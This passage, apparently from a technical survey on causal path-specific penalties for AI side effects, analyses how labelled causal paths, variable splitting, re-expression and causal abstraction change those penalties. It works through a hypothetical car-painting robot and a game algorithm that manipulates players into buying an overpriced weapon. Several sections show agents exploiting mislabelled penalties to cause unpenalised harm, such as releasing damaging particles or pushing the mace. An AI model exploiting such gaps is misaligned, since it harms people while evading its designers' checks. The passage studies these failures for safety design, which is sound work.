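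To find the labelled effect, N must take the value it would have if the car were painted, and S the value it would have if the same car were left alone that same afternoon. We therefore need to know how often an afternoon on which painting would produce an even coat is also one on which the old paint would loosen if the car were left alone. Two models give opposite answers. In the first, the draught dries the coat quickly, so the coat is even only when there is a draught. In the second, the draught ruffles the wet paint, so the coat is even only in still air.

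| Model | Y along the labelled path, draught | Y along the labelled path, still air | Average labelled effect | Unlabelled effect (total minus labelled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even coat only in a draught | 10 (people and dust) | 0 (neither) | 5 | 0 |
| Even coat only in still air | 0 (dust, no people) | 0 (people, no dust) | 0 | 5 |

Both models predict the same results for every experiment, including those that set P, N or S by hand. On any one afternoon, the robot can find out how the new coat would turn out or whether the old paint would shed, but not both. The data therefore can't show whether the penalty for particle paint should be 0 or 5. Avin and colleagues prove their theorem with a similar pair of models that agree on every experiment. When the action works only along the chosen paths, however, the outcome is certain in one model and has a probability of 5/6 in the other.

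The multiplication in Y matters because, if Y were N + 10S, the average labelled effect would depend only on how often people come to a painted car and how often an untouched car sheds dust. Separate experiments can measure each. Avin and colleagues note that experiments can determine path-specific effects in linear models even when there is a witness.

### Why finer experiments don't help

In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) studied what better-designed experiments can measure. In one of their examples, auditors suspect that an automated speeding-ticket system penalises certain car colours. Colour might also affect tickets indirectly, by changing how other drivers react and so how fast the car goes. The auditors recolour the car in the video footage, so the system processes one colour while the people on the road have reacted to another. This lets the auditors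 measure the direct effect of colour on tickets separately from the indirect one.

This works because the auditors choose both colours. In the garage, someone could show the neighbours a picture of an even coat of pink paint while the real car stood unpainted. But the calculation needs the coat that this car would have had that afternoon, which the picture can't show. Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that each unit, such as a patient or an afternoon, can go through a given causal process only once. They prove that, under this assumption, even an experimenter who can set every arrow separately can't observe two versions of the same variable on one unit.

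The experiments limit the penalty to between 0 and 5, because the overlap between even coats and shedding old paint can be anything from none to half of all afternoons. A cautious designer could use 5. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, point out that extra assumptions can sometimes determine how two versions of a variable go together. One is monotonicity, the assumption that an action never pushes a variable in the opposite direction to its usual effect. In the garage, assuming that a draught always spoils the coat would be enough, and it would make the penalty 5.

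A fully specified structural causal model also gives a single answer, as *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so a simulator can compute the penalty. But the programmer who simulates a real garage has to decide how the draught affects the coat. Two simulators that differ on this could fit all the data equally well, yet one could give a penalty of 0 and the other a penalty of 5.

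### Independent noise and hidden witnesses

Suppose the designer keeps dust and the evenness of the coat as separate variables, each with its own noise. Evenness leads only to N and dust only to S, so no variable lies on both a labelled and an unlabelled path. If the two noise terms are independent, we can multiply probabilities from separate experiments. Particle paint produces an even coat half the time, and an untouched car sheds dust half the time. The average labelled effect is 10 × ½ × ½ = 2.5, which leaves an unlabelled effect of 2.5.

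This answer is correct if the draught affects only the dust and something unrelated decides whether the coat comes out even. If one draught affects both, the noise terms are not independent, and the answer can again be anything from 0 to 5. The two actions alone can't show which case holds. There is always dust under particle paint and never a coat without painting, so neither action shows how an even coat and shedding old paint are related.

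Leaving P out of the graph can hide this problem. The arrows then run directly from A to N and from A to S, and the graph has no recanting witness. A designer who also assumes that N and S have independent noise will calculate a penalty of 2.5, but the correct penalty is 0 in one draught model and 5 in the other. The missing variable still connects N and S through the draught. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) credits Shpitser with a more general criterion from 2013, the recanting district, which covers graphs with hidden common causes like this one.

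Some statisticians deliberately use a different quantity. *Types of path-specific causal mediation effects* describes "recanting twins", which replace one version of the witness with a random draw from its distribution. For the garage, this means combining the coat from one afternoon with the dust from another. The resulting effect is 2.5 for each path, and experiments can measure it. But in the model where the coat comes out even only in still air, the labelled effect is 0 every afternoon. In that model, a penalty based on twins would exempt 2.5 units, half the damage, although none of it would have happened without the new dust.

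Splitting P into the parts that lead to N and S would remove the witness from the graph, but the designer would still need an experiment that could change one part without the other. Raghavan and Bareinboim stress that whether this is possible depends on what the experimenter can physically do. If two effects share an intermediate process, deleting it from the graph doesn't let the experimenter set them separately. For the robot, such an experiment would need a paint that gives the same coat on the same afternoon but doesn't stop the old paint from shedding dust.

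## What happens when variables are split or re-expressed?

A designer can also refine a causal model, which means making it more detailed by splitting a variable or adding one along an arrow. Re-expression describes the same states with different variables and loses no information. Both preserve the total effect of an action, but they may change how that effect divides into labelled and unlabelled parts. The robot calculations below are again our own.

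### The total effect stays the same

The total effect is the difference between the outcomes of two actions. A correct refined model predicts the same outcome for each action as the original did, so refinement can change the share of the effect that each path carries but not the total.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, illustrate this with a program that judges from a photograph whether a celebrity is young. They explain its verdicts with a causal model of concepts that people understand, and they compare three possible models:

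- The only concept is the person's age. All of its effect on the photograph, and so on the verdict, is direct.
- The model also includes grey hair and glasses, which become more likely with age. Part of the effect now passes through them.
- The model includes every visible feature that age can alter. The direct effect is now zero.

The total effect of age is the same in all three. Bjøru and colleagues conclude that direct influence "is not a consistent measure".

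The researchers included hair and glasses in the model and used it to generate altered photographs. Among people whom the program had correctly classified as young, making the person old changed the classification with a probability of 0.972. With hair and glasses held fixed, the probability was 0.966, so very little of the effect passed through those two features. But for one woman's photograph, the probability was 0.121, and it fell to 0 with hair and glasses held fixed. The program still classified her as young when only her other features aged, but classified her as old once she also had grey hair or glasses.

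Adding mediators therefore doesn't change a penalty on the total effect, but a penalty on unlabelled effects stays the same only if every new path gets the label of the path it replaces.

### Fumes from the paint

In the robot's original graph, a pink car (C = 1) accounts for one unit of change in the surroundings. Suppose the designer investigates that unit and finds that 0.4 comes from people seeing the colour and 0.6 from solvent fumes. The designer replaces C with two variables, H for the visible colour and F for the fumes, so that

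Y = 0.4H + 0.6F + 10R

where R still records whether the robot has released particles. Both paints give off fumes, so ordinary paint still changes the surroundings by 1 unit and particle paint by 11.

The path through C had a task label. If both new paths keep that label, the fumes are exempt and the penalties remain 0 for ordinary paint and 10 for particle paint. If the designer instead decides the label of each new path anew, the fumes probably lose their exemption, because the owner asked for a pink car, not fumes. The penalty on ordinary paint then rises from 0 to 0.6, although the paint is the same.

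This matters most when the robot could avoid the fumes. Suppose a water-based paint gives the same colour without fumes but adds an effort penalty of 0.1 for the robot.

| Labels after the split | Penalty, water-based paint | Penalty, ordinary paint | Penalty, particle paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited from C | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Chosen afresh | 0 | 0.6 | 10.6 |

With inherited labels, ordinary paint scores 5 and water-based paint scores 4.9, so the robot chooses ordinary paint and produces the fumes. With fresh labels, ordinary paint scores 5 − 0.6β, and the robot switches to water-based paint once the penalty weight β exceeds about 0.17. The inherited label therefore exempts harm that the robot could have avoided by giving up 0.1 points.

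Without the water-based paint, ordinary paint is the best way to do the job, but with fresh labels the robot will leave the car alone if β is above about 8.3. The original labels didn't impose this limit.

The designer can't settle this by asking what the old label meant, because whoever chose it may never have thought about fumes. The rules discussed earlier give different answers. If the goal is a painted car, the fumes follow from achieving it and are exempt. If only unavoidable effects are exempt, the fumes are not exempt once water-based paint is available.

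The designer could then split the visible colour into the owner's pleasure and a neighbour's annoyance, and decide that the task doesn't strictly require either. Enough splitting and strict relabelling would bring back the penalty on total change, along with the robot's incentive to hide the car. Inherited labels prevent this, but they also preserve every mistake in the coarse graph. A manufacturer that doesn't want its robot penalised for fumes has a reason never to split C.

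### Everything else being equal

A new variable can also show that the designer never fully specified the original objective. *Counterfactual control incentives* demonstrates this with the design described earlier, which rewards a recommender according to a frozen model of its users' preferences.

Armstrong and Gorman apply the same design to a mobile game in which an algorithm picks opponents for new players. A manipulative algorithm matches a new player with a stronger one who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, concludes that the weapon was the reason, and buys it. In the causal graph, the choice of opponent affects how the player ranks the weapons, which affects spending. The choice of opponent also affects spending directly.

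To remove the incentive, the designer makes the algorithm predict spending from the rankings the player held before the match, "everything else being equal". But the graph doesn't specify what "everything else" includes, because the direct arrow represents all of it. Armstrong and Gorman therefore add a variable along that arrow for the player's knowledge of how to play.

The first version of the game has a wooden spoon, a longsword and the Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword Of Doom. The player knows at the start that the two swords are equally good, but the second is flashier and costs more. Losing to either sword teaches the player that swords are useful, and losing to the flashy one also makes the player overrate it. With the original rankings restored, the algorithm predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword after either match, so it gains nothing from the manipulation.

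In the second version, the flashy weapon is a mace, which is still no better than the longsword but needs different skills. A player who loses to it starts to learn those skills, so the match now changes both knowledge and rankings. To calculate its objective, the algorithm has to predict what a player would buy with the new knowledge of maces and the old rankings, a combination that never appears in its data.

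Suppose the longsword costs 2 and the mace 10. These prices are ours, but the two models in the table are Armstrong and Gorman's.

| Player's knowledge | Player's rankings | Does the algorithm see this? | Predicted spending if rankings decide | Predicted spending if knowledge decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Original | yes | 2 | 2 |
| Mace | Mace overrated | yes | 10 | 10 |
| Mace | Original | no | 2 | 10 |

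Both models fit all the data. The design works if the algorithm has learned that rankings determine the outcome. If it has learned that knowledge does, restoring the old rankings doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps pushing the mace. Armstrong and Gorman expect this problem whenever the two variables share much of their information, because one can then substitute for the other.

A larger dataset might contain a few players with the missing combination, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how strong the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then choose everyone's opponents based on this one player.

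The mace example resembles the garage draught example, in which two models also agreed on the data but gave different penalties. No experiment could distinguish the two garage models, but the company could test the mace models by teaching some players to use a mace, proving to them that it is no better than the longsword, and seeing what they buy. The original rankings are already on record, so the calculation doesn't need two versions of the same match.

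But the experiment would solve only half of the problem. If it showed that rankings decide what people buy, the algorithm had learned the wrong equation and could correct it. If it showed that people buy the weapon they know how to use, the algorithm's prediction was right, and it would still push the mace through the player's knowledge, which the designer never protected.

Even if the designer also protected knowledge, the direct arrow would still be needed, as one commenter on the post pointed out. For example, an opponent who steals all the player's possessions makes the player buy replacements. The designer could keep moving such influences out of the arrow and protecting each of them, but every step would leave the algorithm less able to raise spending. The commenter noted that picking opponents at random would be simpler.

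The researchers behind the incentive concept replied to the post, agreeing that removing a control incentive doesn't rule out side effects, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. They wrote that the concept captures only an agent's instrumental goals, and that they had renamed it the "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Gorman and Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The researchers accepted that there might be "some interesting subtleties". *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* later listed "incentivized side-effects" as an important subject for future work.

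The reply is correct about what the definition covers. If knowledge decides what players buy, the algorithm has no instrumental reason to change their rankings. But this doesn't help a designer who wanted to stop players from being talked into buying overpriced weapons, and who protected rankings because the graph had no other variable to represent this.

### Splitting the action instead

Splitting can also make a path-specific effect easier to measure. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, discuss a trial in which some smokers quit. The researchers want to know how much of smoking's effect on heart attacks doesn't pass through high blood pressure. They need the heart attack rate among people who smoke but have the blood pressure they would have had if they had quit. As in the garage, no experiment on these variables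 can show what happens to the same person both when they smoke and when they quit.

Pearl had explained the value of such quantities with stories about new products, in this case a nicotine-free cigarette. Robins and Richardson added this story to the graph by splitting smoking into two components, nicotine and everything else in the cigarette. Suppose nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other substances don't affect blood pressure. The rate the researchers need is then the heart attack rate among people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes. It is now the result of an ordinary intervention that sets nicotine to "no" and the rest to "yes".

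If blood pressure and heart attacks have no hidden common cause, the researchers can predict this rate before anyone makes such a cigarette:

rate = sum over blood pressure levels of (rate among smokers at that level) × (share of quitters at that level)

For example, suppose 10% of smokers with high blood pressure have a heart attack, compared with 4% of other smokers, and that 50% of smokers but only 20% of quitters have high blood pressure. The heart attack rate among smokers is 7%, and the predicted rate with nicotine-free cigarettes is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 4% = 5.2%. Once the cigarettes are on sale, a trial can test the prediction.

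The robot's two paints provide such a split. Particle paint contains pigment and particles, while ordinary paint contains only the pigment. Painting a car with ordinary paint therefore tests whether the labelled effect of particle paint is 1. Water-based paint allows a similar test for the fumes because it separates the colour from the solvent.

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, insist that the components of a split variable must be things someone could set. Anyone can define two variables that both equal "smokes" and draw one arrow from each. The existing data will fit this graph because the two variables never differ. To test the graph, researchers need a trial with four groups, in which people receive both components, neither, only the first, or only the second.

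The answer also depends on how the researchers split the treatment. Suppose smoking changes a variable L, which influences both blood pressure and heart attacks. The nicotine might change L, the other substances might, or both might. If only one of them does, the old data give a rate for nicotine-free cigarettes, but the formula depends on which one it is. If both do, the old data give no answer. Robins and colleagues compare this condition to the one about recanting witnesses. At most one of the three graphs is true, and the old trial can't show which.

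A further split can explain why there are two formulas. Suppose tar is what changes L, and the researchers treat tar as a separate component. Both formulas are then correct, but for different products. One gives the heart attack rate for a cigarette without nicotine, and the other gives the rate for a cigarette without nicotine or tar.

Sometimes no product could separate the paths. Robins and Richardson imagine that nicotine raises blood pressure by acting on receptors in the neck, that it damages arteries by acting on identical receptors in the heart, and that the body makes some nicotine of its own. A microscopic cage around the cells in the neck would block the body's own nicotine as well as nicotine from cigarettes. To block only the nicotine from cigarettes, someone would have to attach a chemical tag to it and build a cage that caught only tagged molecules. Robins and Richardson leave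 open whether this makes the path-specific effect meaningless or only shows a lack of imagination. Either way, a designer who labels such a path has no way to check the label.

### The same states in different variables

Re-expression doesn't add or remove any detail. Take the robot's original variables and define

U = C + R and V = C − R

Anyone who knows U and V can recover C = (U + V)/2 and R = (U − V)/2, so no information is lost. Substituting these into Y = C + 10R gives

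Y = 5.5U − 4.5V

| Action | C | R | U | V | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary paint | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Particle paint | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 11 |

A designer who saw only the columns for U and V might well put the task label on the path through U. U is above zero exactly when the robot has painted the car. V is zero both for an untouched car and for one covered in particles, so it looks like a poor guide to whether the task is done.

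With that label, the unlabelled effect is the effect that passes through V, which is −4.5 × 1 = −4.5 for ordinary paint and −4.5 × 0 = 0 for particle paint. The penalty is β times the absolute value of this effect, so ordinary paint scores 5 − 4.5β and particle paint scores 5. The robot therefore prefers particle paint for every positive β, and raising β out of caution strengthens this preference.

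The particles are no longer penalised because their effect now travels by both paths. Of the ten units they cause, 5.5 pass through U and 4.5 through V. The colour's single unit consists of 5.5 through U and −4.5 through V. When the robot uses particle paint, the two contributions through V cancel, so there is nothing to penalise. Penalising only increases in Y would remove the penalty on ordinary paint, but particle paint would still not be penalised.

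No other choice of labels restores the original penalties of 0 and 10:

| Labelled path | Penalty, ordinary paint | Penalty, particle paint |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 11 |
| U only | 4.5 | 0 |
| V only | 5.5 | 11 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

A milder re-expression is harder to notice. Suppose the designer measures pinkness with a sensor, and glitter from the particles raises the reading to W = C + kR, where k is the strength of the glitter. If the model uses W and R as its variables, then Y = W + (10 − k)R. With a label on the path through W, the penalty on particle paint is only 10 − k, so the label exempts four of the ten units of damage at k = 4 and all ten at k = 10. A test with ordinary paint would not reveal this error, because the penalty on ordinary paint is still 0, as it should be.

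### Can anyone set U and leave V alone?

One objection to these results is that they rely on impossible states. To find the unlabelled effect of ordinary paint, we set U to 0 and V to 1, which requires C = ½ and R = −½, a half-pink car and a negative release of particles. Halpern and Hitchcock's rule against logically related variables excludes this model, since U = 1 forces V to be either 1 or −1. The model with the glitter sensor has the same problem, because a reading of 0 alongside released particles would require a negative amount of pink.

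Setting U and leaving V unconstrained doesn't help, because the instruction is ambiguous. U = 1 could mean a pink car with no particles, which changes the surroundings by 1, or particles on an unpainted car, which changes them by 10. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (2022) discusses the same problem with total cholesterol, where different ways of reaching the same level may have very different effects on heart disease. As *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) explains, translating a model into new variables gives predictions only for interventions on the old variables, so we still have to specify what setting U means.

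The robot's own actions don't show which description is better. Ordinary paint changes C without changing R, but this doesn't favour the original variables, because particle paint changes U without changing V. The descriptions differ only in whether the remaining variable can be changed alone. Someone could change R alone by releasing particles without painting the car, but nobody could change V while U stayed at 0, because U is 0 only when there is neither pink nor particles, and that fixes V.

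Even this difference disappears if the amounts can go down as well as up. Suppose C and R measure changes in the amount of pigment and particles, and the robot can also strip old paint and vacuum up existing particles. Every combination of U and V is then possible. Holding U at 0 and setting V to 1 means adding half a unit of pigment and removing half a unit of particles, which really would improve the surroundings by 4.5. Spirtes showed in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that two sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, with a non-trivial translation between them. Under the approach in *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), the choice between such descriptions would depend on which actions are elementary.

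For task labels, the designer can also look at what the owner asked for. The owner wants C = 1 and has no use for particles. In the new variables, this request becomes U + V = 2, which both paints satisfy, so it doesn't single out either path. A variable is a better candidate for a label if the task fixes its value without fixing the others, and if someone could change it without changing the others. Colour meets both conditions. U fails the first, even when the amounts can go down, because the two paints complete the task with different values of U.

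This gives the designer a reason to prefer C and R, but that reason depends on the owner's request. If the owner had instead asked for two treatments on the car, and the shop offered only pigment and particles, the task would be U = 2. A label on the path through U would then exempt all 11 units of change, because the owner's order would include the particles.

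## Which results on causal abstraction carry over to labelled paths?

A causal abstraction maps a detailed causal model to a simpler one so that interventions in the two give matching results. Researchers have defined several versions, some stricter than others. Even a graph that meets the strictest version can still be unsafe to label, although a faithful merger preserves part of what a path-based penalty requires. The robot calculations and the arguments about labels are again our own.

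### Total cholesterol

Researchers believe that one form of cholesterol, HDL, lowers the risk of heart disease and the other, LDL, raises it. *Neural Causal Abstractions* represents this with a small model, inspired by a 2004 paper by Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, in which each form is either high (1) or low (0).

| HDL | LDL | Total (HDL + LDL) | Difference (LDL − HDL) | Risk of heart disease |
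|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |

The effect of setting total cholesterol to 1 in this model depends on which type of cholesterol is high. The risk is 0.1 if the person has high HDL and 0.9 if they have high LDL, and a simpler model that contains only the total can't represent both risks. According to *Neural Causal Abstractions*, real studies of total cholesterol often conflict for this reason.

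The difference works better, though it seems less natural to measure. Two states have a difference of 0, and both carry a risk of 0.1, so a model can treat them as one without loss.

The general rule is the invariance condition. Let τ be the map that translates detailed states into coarse ones, and let f be the equations for any group of variables that the coarse model treats as one. The condition requires that, for every setting u of the noise,

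if τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then τ(f(v₁, u)) = τ(f(v₂, u))

Two detailed states may share a coarse description only if everything that depends on them has the same coarse description in either state. *Neural Causal Abstractions* proves that a coarse model can match the detailed one on every observation, intervention and counterfactual exactly when the detailed model, or another detailed model with the same predictions, meets this condition.

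### The condition applied to two paints

Suppose the robot's designer merges the car's colour C and the released particles R into one variable that records only whether the car is painted. The change in the surroundings, Y, is 1 for ordinary paint and 11 for particle paint, so the merger breaks the invariance condition.

If the designer instead keeps the pair P = (C, R) with all its values, the condition holds. The four pairs give Y = 0, 1, 10 and 11, and the coarse model predicts each correctly. But the only path is then A→P→Y, and any label on it that exempts the colour also exempts the particles.

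The invariance condition depends on the size of effects, but not on where they come from. Suppose a weak batch of particles does only one unit of damage, so that Y = C + R. A pink car without particles and particles without a pink car both give Y = 1, so the condition allows the designer to merge these two states. Under the original labels, the change in Y would be exempt in the first state and penalised in the second. If the model also includes the robot's reward, which depends on the colour, the merger breaks the condition because the two states earn different rewards. Whether the condition allows a merger therefore depends on which consequences the modeller has included.

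Even when the total effect is well defined, its division between paths may not be. Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf (2024), in *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces*, give a valid abstraction of a model with the equations

Y₁ = 3X₁ + X₂ + noise and Y₂ = X₂ + noise

The coarse variables are X = X₁ + X₂ and Y = Y₁ + 2Y₂. Raising X by 1 always raises Y by 3. If the extra unit is in X₁, Y₁ rises by 3. If it is in X₂, Y₁ and Y₂ each rise by 1, so Y rises by 1 + 2 = 3.

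Now suppose the designer puts a task label on effects through Y₁ only. Raising X₁ by 1 has a penalty of 0, and raising X₂ by 1 has a penalty of 2. "Raise X by 1" therefore has a definite effect, but its penalty depends on whether the action raises X₁ or X₂.

### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, compare a series of definitions of abstraction, each stricter than the last. They start with the exact transformation, which Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017. It uses the map τ for states and a separate map ω for interventions. For every intervention i that the modeller allows in the detailed model, it requires that

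distribution of τ(detailed state) after i = distribution of coarse state after ω(i)

We get the same answer whether we intervene in the detailed model and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out in the coarse model.

Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with 99 voters and two campaign advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and the advertisements affect everyone in a group alike. The coarse model replaces the individual votes with three group totals and records only who won. This model is an exact transformation if the only allowed interventions are running or not running the advertisements. If someone could also set a single person's vote, that intervention would have no clear counterpart in the coarse model.

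The definition of an exact transformation is too easy to satisfy. If the modeller allows no interventions and fixes all the noise, two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other.

An exact transformation can fail to preserve labels even when every intervention is allowed. The two models of the draughty garage predict the same result for every experiment, so each is an exact transformation of the other, with τ and ω as identity maps. Yet the penalty for particle paint differs between them.

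Beckers and Halpern address the first problem with the uniform transformation, which requires the models to match for every probability distribution over the detailed model's noise. They prove that the models meet this requirement exactly when each detailed noise setting can be paired with a coarse one that gives matching results under every allowed intervention. The two garage models don't meet it, because only one of them includes afternoons when an untouched car would shed dust and a painted car would get an even coat.

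A uniform transformation can still fail to preserve causal paths, because the modeller is free to choose ω. In one model, X₂ copies X₁, and the only allowed intervention is to set X₁. In another, X₁ and X₂ don't affect each other, and the only allowed intervention is to set both to the same value. The two models' results always match, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other. But only the first has a causal path from X₁ to X₂ to label.

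Beckers and Halpern therefore let τ determine ω. When a detailed intervention fixes some variables, we apply τ to all the states that remain possible. The intervention has a coarse counterpart only if the resulting coarse states are exactly those that some coarse intervention would leave possible. Every coarse state must also correspond to at least one detailed state. A coarse model that meets these requirements and passes the test for a uniform transformation is an abstraction. It is a strong abstraction if every intervention on the coarse variables is also the counterpart of a detailed one.

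The difference between abstraction and strong abstraction matters when coarse variables overlap. Beckers and Halpern describe a square grid of black and white pixels. One coarse variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. We can set both counts together by colouring the pixels, but fixing one can restrict the other because the two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the model is an abstraction but not a strong one.

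The re-expressed robot variables, U = C + R and V = C − R, fail in a similar way. Setting C fixes the sum of U and V, setting R fixes their difference, and setting both C and R fixes both U and V. No intervention on C and R fixes U alone, even if the amounts of pigment and particles can go down as well as up.

Strong abstraction therefore gives a designer who starts from C and R a formal reason to reject U and V, but it would give a designer who starts from U and V the same reason to reject C and R. The definition compares a coarse model with a detailed one, so a designer can't use it to choose which detailed model to start from.

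The strictest definition is constructive abstraction. It is a strong abstraction in which each coarse variable summarises its own group of detailed variables, and no two groups overlap. Beckers and Halpern expect it to be the most useful version in practice. For example, *Neural Causal Abstractions* describes a food scientist who merges the carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish into its calories:

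calories = 4 × carbohydrate + 9 × fat + 4 × protein

Here the scientist merges both variables and values. A dish with 5 grams of carbohydrate and one with 5 grams of protein both have 20 calories, so they become the same coarse state. Under the invariance condition, the scientist can use this merged state to study body weight only if the two dishes affect weight equally.

The model with the merged variable P = (C, R) is a constructive abstraction of the robot's detailed model. Setting P means setting both C and R, which changes the surroundings in the same way in both models. So the merger, which puts the particles on the same path as the colour, meets even the strictest definition of abstraction.

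### What a faithful merger preserves

None of these papers proves a theorem about labelled paths, but the definition of constructive abstraction implies something about the amounts that paths carry.

Suppose a constructive abstraction merges some variables, leaves none out, and doesn't change the action or the outcome. To find the effect along a chosen coarse path, we compute each variable's value under the action and under the baseline. We then set the variables to the required mixture of these values and compute the outcome. Every step is an intervention under one noise setting, and the detailed model has a noise setting that gives the same results. The coarse effect therefore equals the detailed effect along all the paths merged into the chosen one.

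If all the detailed paths that merge into one coarse path share a label, merging them preserves both the labels and the penalty. If their labels differ, the coarse model still gives the correct total for those paths, but it can't divide that total among them.

This guarantee depends on the two models matching on counterfactuals, which is a strong condition. *Neural Causal Abstractions* distinguishes three levels at which a coarse model can match a detailed one: observations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). It proves that matching at all three levels is equivalent to constructive abstraction, provided we may replace either model with another that makes the same predictions.

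A match at one level is weak evidence of a match at the next. In the example of a drug given in two doses, 85% of the patients who take both doses recover. About 94% of these patients are wealthy, and only wealthy patients benefit from the drug. If a doctor made everyone take both doses, only 50% would recover. A coarse model with one variable for treatment and one for recovery can reproduce everything in the observational data and still predict that 85% would recover if everyone were treated.

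The two garage models have the same problem one level up the causal hierarchy. *Neural Causal Abstractions* shows that a match at a lower level of the hierarchy almost never guarantees a match at a higher one. So an engineer who has checked a simplified model against experiments still hasn't checked the penalties it will give.

### When the merger loses information

Researchers often compress data without knowing whether the invariance condition holds. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) extends the theory to these cases by treating an ambiguous coarse intervention as a random choice among the detailed interventions it could stand for.

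In their example, two insurance companies sell three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. Claims succeed 90% of the time under plans 1 and 3, but only 10% under plan 2. An analyst who records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive merges plans 1 and 2, even though their success rates are very different.

If we give someone "a cheap plan", the method assumes that they get plan 1 or plan 2 in the proportions usual for their company. Among people with cheap plans, 80% of the first company's customers have the good one, but only 20% of the second company's do. The chance of a successful claim is therefore

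- first company: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- second company: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

In the detailed graph, the company affects claims only through the plan. In the coarse graph, the company still affects claims after we fix the type of plan, so the graph needs a direct arrow from company to claims. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding such arrows and prove that the resulting graph captures all the constraints among the coarse variables.

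The rules don't provide task labels for the new arrows. If the robot's designer merges the two paints into "painted", the graph gains a direct arrow from the action to the surroundings, because the robot's action determines which paint is on the car. The detailed graph has no such arrow, so the designer has no label to copy.

The effect along the old path is also unclear. To calculate it, we need to know Y when the car is painted but the new arrow carries the baseline action, "do nothing". The method would look at which paint is usually on a car that the robot has left alone, but in this model such a car is never painted. The designer has to fill the gap by assumption:

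| Assumed paint on the car | Labelled effect of particle paint | Unlabelled effect (total minus labelled) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 10 |
| Particle | 11 | 0 |

The total is 11 either way, and the robot's actions provide no data that could settle which row is right.

### Effects that disappear in the coarse model

Some results hold in only one direction. Buchholz and colleagues study perfect abstractions, which map each detailed state to one coarse state, with at least one detailed state for every coarse state. In their definition, one group of variables has an active effect on another if some intervention on the first changes the probability of an event in the second. They prove that an active effect in the coarse model implies an active effect between the corresponding groups in the detailed model.

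The reverse claims are false. A coarse model can merge every state into one, and then nothing has an effect on anything. In a less extreme case, the designer could record only whether the street outside the garage is still standing. The robot's choice of paint would not affect this variable, so a penalty for effects on it would be 0, even though the particles would do 10 units of damage. Finding no effect in a faithful coarse model is therefore not evidence that the robot has done no harm, although finding an effect is evidence that it has changed something.

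Leaving out a variable can also hide two effects that cancel. In another example from Buchholz and colleagues, X raises a mediator M by one unit, M raises Y by one unit, and X directly lowers Y by one unit. In a model without M, X has no effect on Y. Arbital gives an example with the same structure, in which an agent cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate constant. A model containing only the agent's plan and the death rate shows no effect, so a path-based penalty would not penalise the plan.

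These results concern effects between whole groups of variables, so they don't show which path carries an effect. They also use causal spaces, which specify the probabilities that follow each intervention but not what would have happened on the same occasion under a different intervention. The two garage models would therefore be the same causal space.

### What the data can determine after merging

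A causal effect is identifiable in a graph if the observational data determine it in every model with that graph. In another one-way result, Nykänen and colleagues show that if merging creates no loops, any effect between variables outside the merged group that is identifiable in the merged graph is also identifiable in the original. Researchers can use the same formula, replacing the merged variable with the variables it contains.

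An effect that is identifiable in the original graph may not be identifiable after merging. One reason is that merging can create a new causal path, such as the earlier path from the robot to road noise through "condition of the car". If a hidden common cause also links the two ends of a new path, the data may no longer be enough to distinguish the common cause's influence from a causal effect.

Nykänen and colleagues therefore look for mergers that preserve identifiability in both directions. They prove that any one of three conditions is sufficient for coherent groups. The first is the condition mentioned earlier, which rules out hidden causes shared with outside variables. The other two allow such causes if they and all the observed outside causes act on a single member of the group. Of these two, one also restricts the routes inside the group, and the other forbids chains of hidden causes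 from the group to its effects. Some mergers preserve identifiability without meeting any of the three conditions.

They demonstrate the method on a published graph about the use of sleep medication, after adding some hidden causes. They want to know how demography, socioeconomic status and population density affect medication use, separately and together. They merge four variables into one node and three into another, then combine those two nodes, so that one node replaces seven. Each effect of interest is identifiable in the final graph if and only if it is identifiable in the original.

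These theorems are about total effects, but one direction carries over to labelled effects by a similar argument. Any detailed model can be rewritten, without losing information, so that the merged variables form a single list. If the data determine the effect along a path in every model with the merged graph, they must determine it in the rewritten model. The formula for the merged path's effect then gives the combined effect of all the detailed paths that were merged into it.

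The other direction fails even for mergers that are safe for total effects. In the version of the garage example with independent noise, the evenness of the coat and the shedding of dust form a coherent group with no hidden causes, so they meet the condition for a safe merger. But merging them creates a recanting witness, so the data no longer determine the penalty, although they still determine the total effect.

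### Finding variables to merge automatically

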